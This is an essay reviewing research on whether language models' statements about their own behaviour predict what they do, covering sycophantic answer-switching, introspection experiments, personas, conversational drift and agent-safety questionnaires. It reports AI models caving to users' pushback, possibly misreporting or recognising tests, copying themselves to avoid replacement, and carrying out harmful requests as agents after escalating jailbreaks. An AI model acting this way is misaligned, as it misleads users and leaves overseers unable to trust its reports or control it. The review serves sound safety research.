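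The replies suggest that models give a different kind of answer about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the development data, 72% of answers were exactly zero when the final question was about the model itself, compared with 49% when only the subject of that question was changed to AI agents in general. A model might state a policy for itself, "I would not", but then say, when asked about AI agents in general, that a typical assistant gives a lot of weight to a confident user. This fits the idea that "no" can express how a model should behave rather than predict how it will.

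If a model knew its own tendencies and the norm hid them, the gap between its two answers should partly reflect how it differs from other models. Blandfort and Pawar looked for this and found correlations between −0.03 and 0.05, which are consistent with no relationship. They also used a survey technique that lets respondents hide an embarrassing answer. The model reports only how many items on a list it would do, and the researchers compare totals for lists with and without the sensitive item. This also revealed no hidden self-knowledge.

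Describing the behaviour more explicitly can make the denial stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for choosing the high-scoring wrong answer was 75% when the description was general, but zero when the behaviour was plainly described as choosing a wrong answer for points.

The study doesn't rule out self-knowledge. Most single correlations use 7 to 33 conditions, and in the tests with long interactions the model saw only the opening situation, so it also had to predict how the interaction would unfold. The larger models' self-reports were 0.02 better than the smaller ones', with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Some larger models never misbehaved in certain agent tests, which left no variation for them to predict. They may have been well behaved, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. The checks for concealment can't fully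 distinguish a model that lacks the information from one that strategically misreports it.

### Training a model on its own record

Even if models lack self-knowledge by default, training might provide it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. They chose a quirk that varies a lot between models: how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". General knowledge about AI assistants doesn't help much in predicting this quirk for a particular model.

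The training worked on new topics of the same kind. The correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's predictions and its own quirk rose from 0.46 to 0.93, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from −0.17 to 0.72. But fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the behaviour, so the trained model may no longer behave the way it was trained to predict. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and at 0.85 with its new behaviour. Llama's matched its new behaviour better, though it had changed more. A developer could measure the new behaviour and train again, but that might shift the behaviour again. Repeating the training works only if these shifts shrink until the model's predictions match its behaviour. Gemma-4-31B nearly reached that point in one round because training hardly changed its behaviour.

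Part of an apparent gain can also come from a model becoming more like other models. After training, Gemma's self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.41. The behaviour of other models, which did not receive this training, also became a better predictor of Gemma's behaviour, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more like them. That leaves a gain of about 0.29 that is specific to Gemma's self-reports.

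Blandfort and Pawar then repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four newer models and checked whether it helped with broader questions. The accuracies below are for properties of single answers on held-back topics. The correlations are averages over up to four of the behavioural tests, computed on development data.

| Model | Accuracy on single answers | Self-reports from a description | Self-predictions from exact questions |
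|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

All four models became better at predicting single answers, and Qwen3-30B's accuracy more than doubled, but the models' knowledge of their own tendencies hardly changed. This is good evidence that the two abilities are separate, and that success at predicting single answers is not a reason to trust a model's answer to the pushback question.

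### Trained-in tendencies and injected concepts

Other experiments provide stronger evidence of self-knowledge. Lindsey (2026) reviews several of them in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices, and the models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked about their attitude to risk. Other models, trained on insecure code, described their own code as insecure. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes, and it could report those weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices.

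Song and colleagues suggest that the insecure-code result may rely on associations from earlier training, since text about unsafe code often calls it unsafe. That explanation doesn't work well for random weights, because no earlier text could have contained them. These models seem to learn something about themselves from examples of behaviour. But an outsider with the same examples could probably work out the weights too, so the result doesn't establish privileged self-access.

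Betley and colleagues' results are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's. Betley and colleagues asked about the direction of one tendency deliberately instilled by training, while Blandfort and Pawar asked in which exam subjects or scenarios a model's ordinary tendencies are stronger. A model could correctly describe itself as risk-seeking and still be unable to tell whether it gives way more often in law or in medicine.

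Lindsey distinguishes self-modelling from introspection. A model that predicts its own behaviour models itself, however it arrives at the prediction. Introspection requires more:

- The description of the internal state must be accurate.
- It must depend on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description.
- The influence must be internal, which rules out a model that reads its own earlier output and draws conclusions from it.
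- The model must represent the fact that it is in the state, rather than just turning the state into words.

A model that outputs "I am a transformer-based language model" because developers trained it to meets the first condition but not the second. Lindsey thinks that Binder and colleagues' models have an advantage in predicting themselves because they can use their own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't require awareness of their own processing.

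To test for introspection, Lindsey altered the activations of Claude models, which are the numbers a model computes while processing text. In one example, he recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a similar prompt without capitals. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials.

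In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated sentence. When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model called it an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, the model said the word was intentional and gave a reason. Its report therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, but the reason was made up.

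These results are evidence that a model's statements can sometimes reflect what is happening inside it, though Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. We can't learn much from them about hypothetical questions, because when somebody asks about pushback that hasn't happened, the model isn't giving in yet and has no such state to detect.

### One answer and a rate over many

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the experiments disagree for a reason similar to the difference between a car's current speed and its average speed over a year. The speedometer shows the current speed, but somebody has to keep a log to find the average.

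When a model works out the second letter of its own answer, it may compute the answer in the process. Training then only has to teach it to output a property of that answer. By contrast, the model's weights determine how often it gives way across hundreds of exchanges, but no single computation contains that rate. Fine-tuning can teach the model which rate goes with which type of question, and we would expect this to help only near the topics the training covers. Blandfort and Pawar found this pattern, though they offer the explanation as a hypothesis.

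The predictions from exact test questions are hard to explain on this account. For these, the model predicted its behaviour on each question in a separate call, and the researchers averaged the predictions. The model could have worked through each question as it would on the real test, which should have given it an advantage over outsiders.

On the development data, when models were asked to predict how a different, named model would do on exam questions, their predictions fitted their own results better (0.28) than the named model's (0.21). They seem to have worked through the questions and let their own results influence the prediction. But on the final test data, models' predictions about themselves fitted their own exam results hardly better than other models' (0.43 against 0.40), so the evidence that a model's answer is about itself is weak.

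Perhaps models can simulate their own answers but rarely do so without prompting. Blandfort and Pawar propose testing this by having the model write out its reply first and then turn it into a prediction. If predictions improve a lot, the information was available and the model wasn't using it. They also suggest showing the model all the questions at once and asking for one overall rate. If that rate is less accurate than separate predictions, combining cases is part of the problem. With an open model, researchers could also look for its future rates directly in its activations.

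### Querying a copy that hasn't seen the information

If a model rejects a loan application and the applicant asks what would have changed the decision, the model might answer, "I would have approved it if your income had been higher." This self-generated counterfactual explanation is a claim about the model's decision boundary, the line between inputs that lead to one answer and those that lead to another. A tester can check the claim by changing the income and running the model again.

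Some evidence suggests that models are bad at predicting their own choices. Lindsey cites work by Laine and colleagues in which models did only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules they would apply. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) studies the related question of what a model would have decided if it hadn't known something.

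They wrote 65 scenarios with a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as a loan or a promotion. Each had eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, and one blinded version without either. They scored each answer by the log odds of "yes":

$$\text{response} = \log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

The table shows the average distance between a model's answer with the information and its answer to the blinded version. A model that perfectly simulated not knowing would score zero.

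| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only from a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 would move a model from a 50% chance of saying yes to 79% or 21%, and a distance of 5.46 would move it to 99.6% or 0.4%. Asking the models directly what they would have said without the information therefore produced answers further from the truth than giving no instruction.

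The instructions reduced some of the differences between groups. With the redacted version, the models no longer had a detectable systematic bias by race or gender, but their answers were still far from the ones they gave when blinded. The instructions could also overcorrect. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 with no instruction and disfavoured them by 1.95 when it was told to answer as if it didn't know the applicants' gender.

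Unlike a person, a model can get an answer from a copy of itself that hasn't seen the information. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to answer as if they didn't know the information, GPT-4.1 used the tool 35% of the time and Qwen 8%. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in the prompts it sent, but it left a gendered pronoun in 18% of them. Qwen left one in 65%. When the researchers instead supplied the output from a correctly redacted prompt, the models came much closer to their blinded decisions and sided with users' opinions much less often.

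In the running example, a user disagrees with a correct answer and the model is about to change it. The model could send only the original question to a copy. If the copy gives the original answer again, the user's disagreement probably caused the change, although random variation could also have caused it. Asking a few more copies would help distinguish the two. This does not answer the general question about pushback, since somebody would still have to write the exchanges and decide how much each one counts. A fresh copy also lacks legitimate information from the conversation unless the prompt includes it.

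The copy's answer can also help show why a model is biased. In most cases, the models deferred to the blinded answer, but in some they sided with the user even after seeing it. Christian and Mazor describe this as knowing bias, because the model was shown what it would have said, so a failure to work that out can't explain the bias.

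## How answers and behaviour hold up from one conversation to the next

A tester might ask a model on Monday whether it would abandon a correct answer if a user pushed back. Users who push back on Tuesday do so in new sessions that contain neither the question nor the model's reply, so the reply helps them only if something stays the same between sessions.

A model's self-report, its behaviour and the link between them could each stay the same from one conversation to the next. The link holds if the model gives way more often in the subjects where it predicts that it will. Suppose that on Monday a model predicts that it will give way on 10% of its correct answers in law and 20% in medicine, and then does exactly that. The table shows three possible results for Tuesday.

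| What stays the same | Tuesday's predictions (law, medicine) | Tuesday's measured rates (law, medicine) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the self-report | 10%, 20% | 20%, 10% |
| Only the behaviour | 20%, 10% | 10%, 20% |
| Only the link | 20%, 10% | 20%, 10% |

The weights are the same on both days, so any real difference must come from the context. In the last row, Tuesday's system prompt might say that the user is a judge, which makes the model defer more about law and also predict that it will. The model then predicts its own behaviour perfectly within each day, but Monday's prediction is wrong about Tuesday. A tester who asks the question and measures the behaviour in the same session can't detect this.

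### Personality questionnaires

Psychologists often describe people by the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave language models standard questionnaires about these traits and self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour and pursue goals. They compared six open-weight models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The assistants described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their trait scores varied less when the researchers repeated the questions. Their scores also correlated much as people's do. For example, self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism.

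The researchers then gave twelve assistant models tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty about their own confidence, and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some traits may still have been related to behaviour, since 24% is more than the roughly 5% that chance alone usually produces. But a tester who knew that a model called itself agreeable could not have predicted whether it would be more sycophantic or less.

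### Asking about the specific behaviour

A weak link between models' scores on broad traits and their behaviour might be due more to the questionnaire than to the models. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, note that broad traits predict specific behaviours weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. A person's stated intention to do a particular thing predicts it much better, with a correlation of about 0.47. Earlier studies had also put the questionnaire and the task in separate sessions, which could explain a weak link.

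They therefore used the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological theory on which people's intentions depend on their attitude to an act, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have. Its questions name the behaviour and the setting. Instead of asking whether the model is cautious, the questionnaire asks whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game. The study covers eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and four tasks:

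- In the risk task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over when some win points and others lose them.
- In the sycophancy task, the model answers a moral dilemma, reads someone's opposing opinion and answers again.
- In the honesty task, the model answers factual questions, says how confident it is, and later rates its confidence again.
- In the implicit-bias task, the model matches words to social groups, which can reveal stereotyped associations.

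The sycophancy task is the closest to the running example, although a moral dilemma has no agreed correct answer to abandon.

For each task, the researchers wrote questionnaires about two opposite policies, such as judging independently and deferring when uncertain. They ran each model under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt. For each model and task, this gave about 54 self-reports, each paired with a behaviour score. The score is high when the model's choices match the policy in the questionnaire. The prompts contained no instruction to act consistently with the questionnaire answers.

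When the questionnaire and the task were in the same session, the average correlation for risk, sycophancy and honesty was 0.40, which is within the range for people. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same three tasks.

These averages give extra weight to strong correlations, because Kocielnik and colleagues averaged them on a transformed scale:

$$\bar r = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\sum_i (n_i - 3)\,\operatorname{artanh} r_i}{\sum_i (n_i - 3)}\right)$$

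Here $r_i$ is the correlation for one model and task, and $n_i$ is the number of pairs used to calculate it. The transformation is standard, but with equal $n_i$ it turns correlations of 0 and 0.9 into an average of 0.63 instead of their simple mean, 0.45. The models varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an overall correlation of 0.75, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had −0.53, so its answers tended to be the opposite of its behaviour.

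### Moving the questionnaire to another session

In the second half of the experiment, the model answered the questionnaire in one session and did the task in a new one, with the same temperature, seed and system prompt. The stability columns below compare the same-session runs with the separate-session runs.

| Task | Link, same session | Link, separate sessions | Stability of self-reports | Stability of behaviour |
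|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

From one conversation to the next, most of the link between answers and behaviour remained for honesty, but it disappeared for sycophancy. Over all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B kept a reliably positive link. Llama's rose from 0.38 to 0.66, while Qwen3-235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

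The self-reports about sycophancy were fairly stable, so the collapse came from a change in behaviour. Several models almost never switched their answer when the questionnaire was in the same session, but switched 75% to 100% of the time when it wasn't. The questionnaire's content also mattered. After questions about judging independently, the rate of switching was at or near zero in 99.7% of runs, but after questions about deferring when uncertain, it ranged from 0 to 100%.

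An audit that asked these models about sycophancy and then tested them in the same conversation could therefore conclude that they resist it, when users in new conversations would find them sycophantic. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate sessions for any test meant to predict behaviour in deployment.

The behaviour figure of −0.02 compares sessions that contain a questionnaire with sessions that don't, so it doesn't show that sycophancy varies from one ordinary session to the next. A model that always gave way in new sessions but never after the questionnaire would be perfectly predictable for ordinary users. Measuring stability between ordinary sessions would take two sets of sessions without a questionnaire.

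### The reversed link for implicit bias

On the implicit-bias task, stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped choices, and moving the questionnaire made little difference. This negative relationship was strongest in the two Claude models, at −0.97 and −0.95. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the pattern with research on people, where stated attitudes predict implicit associations only weakly and sometimes in reverse, especially when people are trying hard to suppress a bias. They suggest that safety training changed the models' statements about bias more than their associations.

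The scoring may provide a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. Suppose a model always rates its intention to sort without bias at 5 out of 5 and its intention to sort by intuition at 2, but makes the same stereotyped choices every time. Its choices would match the unbiased policy poorly and the intuitive policy well, so the correlation between its stated intentions and its choices would be strongly negative even though the intentions had no effect on the choices. The stability of 0.98 fits this explanation, since the choices hardly changed with the context.

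On either explanation, the self-report is wrong in the same way in every session. It would mislead anyone who took it at face value, though someone who knew about the reversal could use it to predict the model's choices.

### How answering changes what happens next

A model's reply becomes part of the context for everything it generates later in the session. If a model writes that it intends to judge independently and a user then disputes its answer, the model generates its next reply from text that includes that stated intention. According to Kocielnik and colleagues, asking a model to evaluate a policy acts as a weak behavioural instruction. The model tends to adopt the policy without being told to follow it.

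People show a similar effect. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) describes an experiment in which Steven Sherman (1980) asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Of these people, 49% predicted that they would, and 31% agreed when later asked to do it. Among people who had made no prediction, only 4% agreed.

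The predictions were 18 percentage points too high compared with what the same people later did, and 45 points too high compared with what people did when nobody had asked them for a prediction. Sherman called such errors self-erasing, because making the prediction moves behaviour towards it. He suggested that people who make a prediction imagine doing the thing and think of reasons to do it.

The effect may not be equally strong everywhere. Greenwald and colleagues tried the method on students before the 1984 US presidential election. All 32 students who were asked whether they would vote said yes. Excluding those whose claims the researchers couldn't confirm, about 87% of them voted, compared with 62% of students who made no prediction. The study had only 60 students, and the difference was barely statistically significant. In a companion study on registering to vote, the registration rate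 was about 10 points higher among those who were asked, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

A person remembers the prediction the next day, but a model in a new session has no record of it unless the product has saved a note. This would explain why the questionnaire had a large effect on sycophancy in the same session and none in a new one. It also means that a tester needs to measure the rate in sessions where nobody has asked the question, because asking can make the model's answer look more accurate than it is for users who haven't asked.

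Kocielnik and colleagues' design doesn't show whether the change comes from the questions or from the model's replies. Zheng and colleagues found, using workplace reports, that text from an earlier turn can shift a model's choices even when the model didn't write it. A tester could separate the effect of the question from that of the reply by pushing back after each of three versions of the conversation: one with only the question, one with the model's own reply, and one with the opposite reply in its place. If the model behaved the same way in all three, the change would come from the question alone.

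### Predicting and deciding

A person asked whether she will vote tomorrow can answer by estimating how likely she is to go, using evidence such as how often she has voted before, or by deciding whether to vote. The philosopher Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people normally speak about their own intentions by deciding, and that someone who could learn what she intends only by studying her own record would be treating herself like another person.

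Predicting what you will do and deciding what to do call for different information. Osberg and Shrauger (1986), in *Self-Prediction*, found that people predicting their own behaviour benefit from considering their base rates, meaning how often they have done something before. But someone deciding whether to vote should think about the election, since her past record gives her little reason to vote or not.

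Sherman's results suggest that his participants were doing some of both, because prediction alone doesn't obviously explain why answering raised their rate of helping from 4% to 31%.

A similar test for a model's claim that it would keep its answer is to compare its behaviour in sessions with and without the question. If the model keeps its answers in both, the claim works as a prediction, whatever produced it. If it keeps them only after saying that it would, the claim works more like a decision that lasts until the session ends. Several models in the sycophancy task fit the second pattern. The implicit-bias answers fit neither, because the models made stereotyped choices whether or not they had said they intended to avoid them.

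Something can work like a decision in this way without being one. A person who decides to keep an answer normally has reasons and can drop the decision if the reasons turn out to be bad. A model might instead be continuing a pattern in the text, in which case a sentence from somebody else could have the same effect. The tester could insert "I would keep my answer" as a different assistant's reply and see whether the model then gives way less often. If the drop is as large as when the model gives that reply itself, the effect has little to do with the model having made up its own mind.

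The difference also affects what a developer should do about a false "I would". If it is a bad prediction, the developer could try to make the model's answers more accurate. If it is a good policy that the model doesn't carry into new sessions, the developer should keep the answer and change the behaviour, by putting the policy in every system prompt or training the model to follow it.

### Personas in the prompt

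A system prompt that describes who the model is could give separate sessions something in common. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this with 30 short character descriptions that varied in occupation, background and personality. Self-reports became more stable between sessions for 75% of model-task combinations, but their link with behaviour did not recover. The link rose only from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy, and it fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. None of the nine models that lacked a reliable positive link gained one.

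Han and colleagues found the same split in their earlier study. When they told models to act as an agreeable person, the models rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy barely changed. This may be because a model that has just read that it is agreeable can repeat this on a questionnaire, but the description doesn't specify what to do when a user disputes its view of a moral dilemma.

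When a company gives its assistant a custom persona, a distinctive and consistent self-description is therefore poor evidence of distinctive behaviour. Prompts may still change behaviour. Unlike these character descriptions, a system prompt that tells the assistant to keep correct answers unless the user gives a reason to change them addresses the behaviour directly.

### Drift within a long conversation

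A persona can also weaken during a single session. According to the review in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama-2-70B talked to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes their suggested explanation, which is that the system prompt makes up less of the context as a conversation grows, so it has less influence on the reply.

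More recent measurements suggest that the subject of the conversation matters as well as its length. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of three open-weight models. They averaged a model's activations while it behaved as a normal assistant and subtracted the average while it played hundreds of other characters, such as a pirate or a ghost. The difference is a direction along which they could measure how close any reply was to the default assistant.

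They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the default when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on a steady build-up over the conversation, although each message also reflects what came before it.

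Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, looked for drift in 57 real sessions in which people had used AI agents, mostly for programming. They copied a session up to some point, added an unrelated question to the copy, recorded the reply and threw the copy away. This avoids the problem that Sherman found, because the question could not affect the original session. They compared each reply with one that followed meaningless filler of the same length and structure. In one case, a model said it had no favourite programming language after reading filler, but chose Python after a real session.

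A judge model scored how closely each reply resembled a typical assistant's, on a scale from 0 to 3. In a test of 23 models on one long session, the scores of 17 differed by at least 0.30 points between the real text and the filler. Across the larger set of sessions, the drift was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly over hours of work. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, which suggests that the cause is working material in general rather than the history of one session.

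The measured drift depends heavily on the judge. When Ding and colleagues used judges from five model families on the larger set, the scores differed even on the direction of the average effect. Counts of hedging, expressions of preference and reply length, which need no judge, did show a change. All 23 models had also read a session produced by Claude, so most were continuing another model's work. In a later extension to newer models, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

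A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual replies in nearly every model. Since the reminder describes the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, the model's denial of having any is unsurprising. The denial isn't necessarily more accurate than "Python", because training may have taught the model to deny preferences whether or not its choices show any. The experiment does show that a self-report from an empty session can differ from one the same model gives in the middle of a task.

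For the running example, a tester could make two copies of a long working session, ask the pushback question at the end of one, and actually push back at the end of the other. None of these studies did this, so we don't know whether the drift affects how often models abandon correct answers.

### Training on first-person statements

A developer who wants "I would keep my answer" to hold in every session without repeating it in the prompt has to change the model's weights. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic says it uses the document in training. A model trained this way might answer a hypothetical question by describing the conduct that the document recommends. Its answer could then be the same in every session even when its behaviour falls short of that conduct. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's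 behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.

Anthropic also writes that training on narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the user, it might generalise this into a view of itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the user.

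In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on ten open-weight models. They started from Aaron Beck's theory in clinical psychology that a few core beliefs people hold about themselves shape how they react, what they notice and whether they try. They chose three pairs of opposite beliefs: being worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable.

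For each belief, another model wrote about 343 short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The events and instructions were the same for all six beliefs, and the reactions rarely named the belief. The researchers trained a separate version of each model on each set of reactions. They then presented 96 new situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. They did not ask the model to pick a reply. Instead, they calculated how likely the model was to produce each one:

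$$\text{score} = \frac{\log P(w_1) + \log P(w_2) + \dots + \log P(w_n)}{n}$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens of the reply, and $P(w_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to $w_i$ given the context and the preceding tokens. Dividing by $n$ keeps replies from scoring higher just because they are shorter. The reply with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

Wu and colleagues' main analysis tested models only on kinds of question that the training hadn't covered, such as why an event happened or what the person would do next. Before training, the models chose the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected from guessing. After training on that belief, they chose its reply 31% to 41% of the time. Training on neutral reactions didn't have this effect. A general shift towards gloomy or cheerful replies couldn't fully explain the increase, although models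 trained to be "unlovable" moved more towards "worthless".

The training also changed behaviour on other tasks. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable chose "I don't know" more often than models trained on the opposite belief. On factual questions that both versions answered correctly when "I don't know" wasn't an option, they chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. The shift in beliefs remained at 44% to 88% of its original size when Wu and colleagues removed the system prompt or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt.

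This route therefore affects behaviour in new sessions, which an answer in the context can't do. Fine-tuning a model on its own behavioural record teaches it to describe what it already does, whereas these reactions were invented and the model's behaviour became more like them.

It is less clear whether the models took "I" to mean themselves. Models trained on their own supposed reactions changed their judgements about other people, including a character who never appeared in training, about as much as their judgements about themselves. They may have learned a general outlook on people more than a belief about themselves. Presenting the same sentences as another person's thoughts still produced about three-quarters to four-fifths of the shift.

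Putting a belief in the prompt, as a statement, a character description or a description with examples, also reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Personas, by contrast, had a weak effect on sycophancy, perhaps because a general character sketch has no direct connection to the task, while a belief that one is incapable bears directly on whether to attempt a question.

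The "incapable" models were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely than the "capable" ones to stop after being told that an answer was wrong, but none of the beliefs changed how much models conformed to other people's views. A model trained to describe itself as capable might therefore keep trying after criticism but still adopt a user's mistaken answer. Wu and colleagues did not train models on statements such as "I would keep my answer" or test long conversations, so it remains unknown whether such training would make a model keep its answers when challenged.

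## Whether answers about a described situation predict conduct in it

Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask a model what it would do. One item in TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, casts the model as a babysitter who can either keep a child safe or expose the child to something lethal. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that good answers to such questions are poor evidence that a model is safe once it can act.

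They are mainly concerned with agents. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is a program that feeds the model information, gives it tools and carries out the commands it writes. The argument has four steps:

1. A questionnaire needs construct validity, meaning that its scores track what it claims to measure. A questionnaire about extraversion has it if high scorers really do behave in more extraverted ways.
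2. Safety is a broad tendency. It covers what a model does in every scaffold and situation where people are likely to use it.
3. A questionnaire about safety therefore relies on two assumptions. Scaffold-generalization means that the bare model's answers carry over to agents built on it. Situation-generalization means that behaviour carries over from some real situations to others.
4. Scaffold-generalization is probably false, and nobody has enough evidence to rely on situation-generalization.

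The first three steps are hard to dispute if the questionnaire claims to measure something as broad as safety. A questionnaire about a narrow risk in chat doesn't have to generalize to agents, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that such a questionnaire could be valid. They call their case against scaffold-generalization preliminary and regard the question as empirical and still open.

### A short scenario and an agent's input

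The main illustration is a model that could copy itself to avoid replacement. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a short passage saying that it works inside an AI company, has found an email about its retirement, and will be replaced tomorrow by a version with more safety training. It also reads that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it will.

An agent in the same position would receive a jumble of office data, including colleagues' lunch plans, a fire safety policy, some chat about a rival company's agent, and a folder with instructions for updating models. In one email, a manager announces that the company will switch to a new model version tomorrow and looks forward to its longer context window. Nobody states that the new version will replace the agent reading the email or mentions making a copy.

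A questionnaire picks out the morally relevant facts for the model, while a model acting as an agent has to find them and work out what they imply. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether it would take an action might never notice the chance to take it as an agent. A questionnaire can't avoid this problem, because asking about a possibility draws attention to it.

The outputs also differ, since the questionnaire takes a yes or no answer, while an agent acts through a series of small commands that may each look harmless. An agent following the instructions in the folder might copy the old model's files as a backup. Whether that counts as escaping would depend on where the agent put the files and what it did next.

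An agent also sees the result of each command and adjusts, whereas a questionnaire usually ends after one reply. Long interactions can change behaviour in ways that a single reply doesn't reveal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that models make more mistakes when their earlier replies contain errors. They also cite a method that gradually escalates a conversation until the model breaks its rules, which worked 56% of the time on GPT-4, an old model.

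The remaining difference is in internal processing. A scaffold can prompt a model to plan, split a task into parts, and store notes for later. The difference has narrowed because many current models also reason before they answer a questionnaire, but they still do so without notes from earlier work or an existing plan to continue.

All four differences affect the pushback question. Suppose a coding agent has correctly identified a bug, and a colleague disagrees in the middle of a long discussion about something else. The agent never sees a sentence saying that its answer is correct or that a user has pushed back. If it gives way, it may edit a function and delete a test without writing that it has changed its mind.

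### Does behaviour in chat carry over to agents?

These differences matter only if they change how models behave. Some of the evidence that they do is about capability. In one experiment that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite, a model with tools answered 27.3% of a set of time-related questions correctly, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without them. In another, a simple scaffold raised success at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to 74%. But a scaffold can change what a model is able to do without changing what it tends to do.

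They also argue that people would have little incentive to develop scaffolds if they could infer the scaffolds' effects from the bare model's answers. This doesn't follow, because people build agents to get work done, and would still want it done even if they could predict how the agent would do it.

The evidence about harmful requests is better. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a finding by Andriushchenko and colleagues that models which usually refuse such requests in chat often carry them out inside a scaffold, even without a jailbreak. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard training with human feedback to a misaligned model, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. One explanation is that this kind of training mostly compares short replies given to short prompts, so its effects, like questionnaire results, generalize poorly to agentic tasks.

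Neither experiment included a question about what the model would do, and refusing a request in chat is conduct rather than a prediction about conduct. A model could behave differently in chat and as an agent and still describe both correctly, if it had accurate information about how it acts with tools and reported it honestly.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that a model knows how it would act in a described situation. The text in its initial training can't include records of its own behaviour, because the model doesn't exist yet, and later training does little to reward predicting that behaviour. They grant that Binder and colleagues, and Betley and colleagues, found some self-knowledge after fine-tuning, but argue that predicting an agent's conduct is harder. Since a short description fits many real situations, the model would have to estimate how it would act across a representative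 sample of them, including the rare ones where it might do serious harm.

A model may not honestly report how it would behave. It might tell users what they want to hear, deceive them to protect its own goals, or play a character who doesn't know how the model behaves.

Blandfort and Pawar's results fit the doubts about self-knowledge, but also suggest that scaffolds only partly explain why models predict their own conduct poorly. The pushback test involves no tools and only a short exchange, yet the models' predictions from a description of it were almost useless.

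### General statements and particular cases

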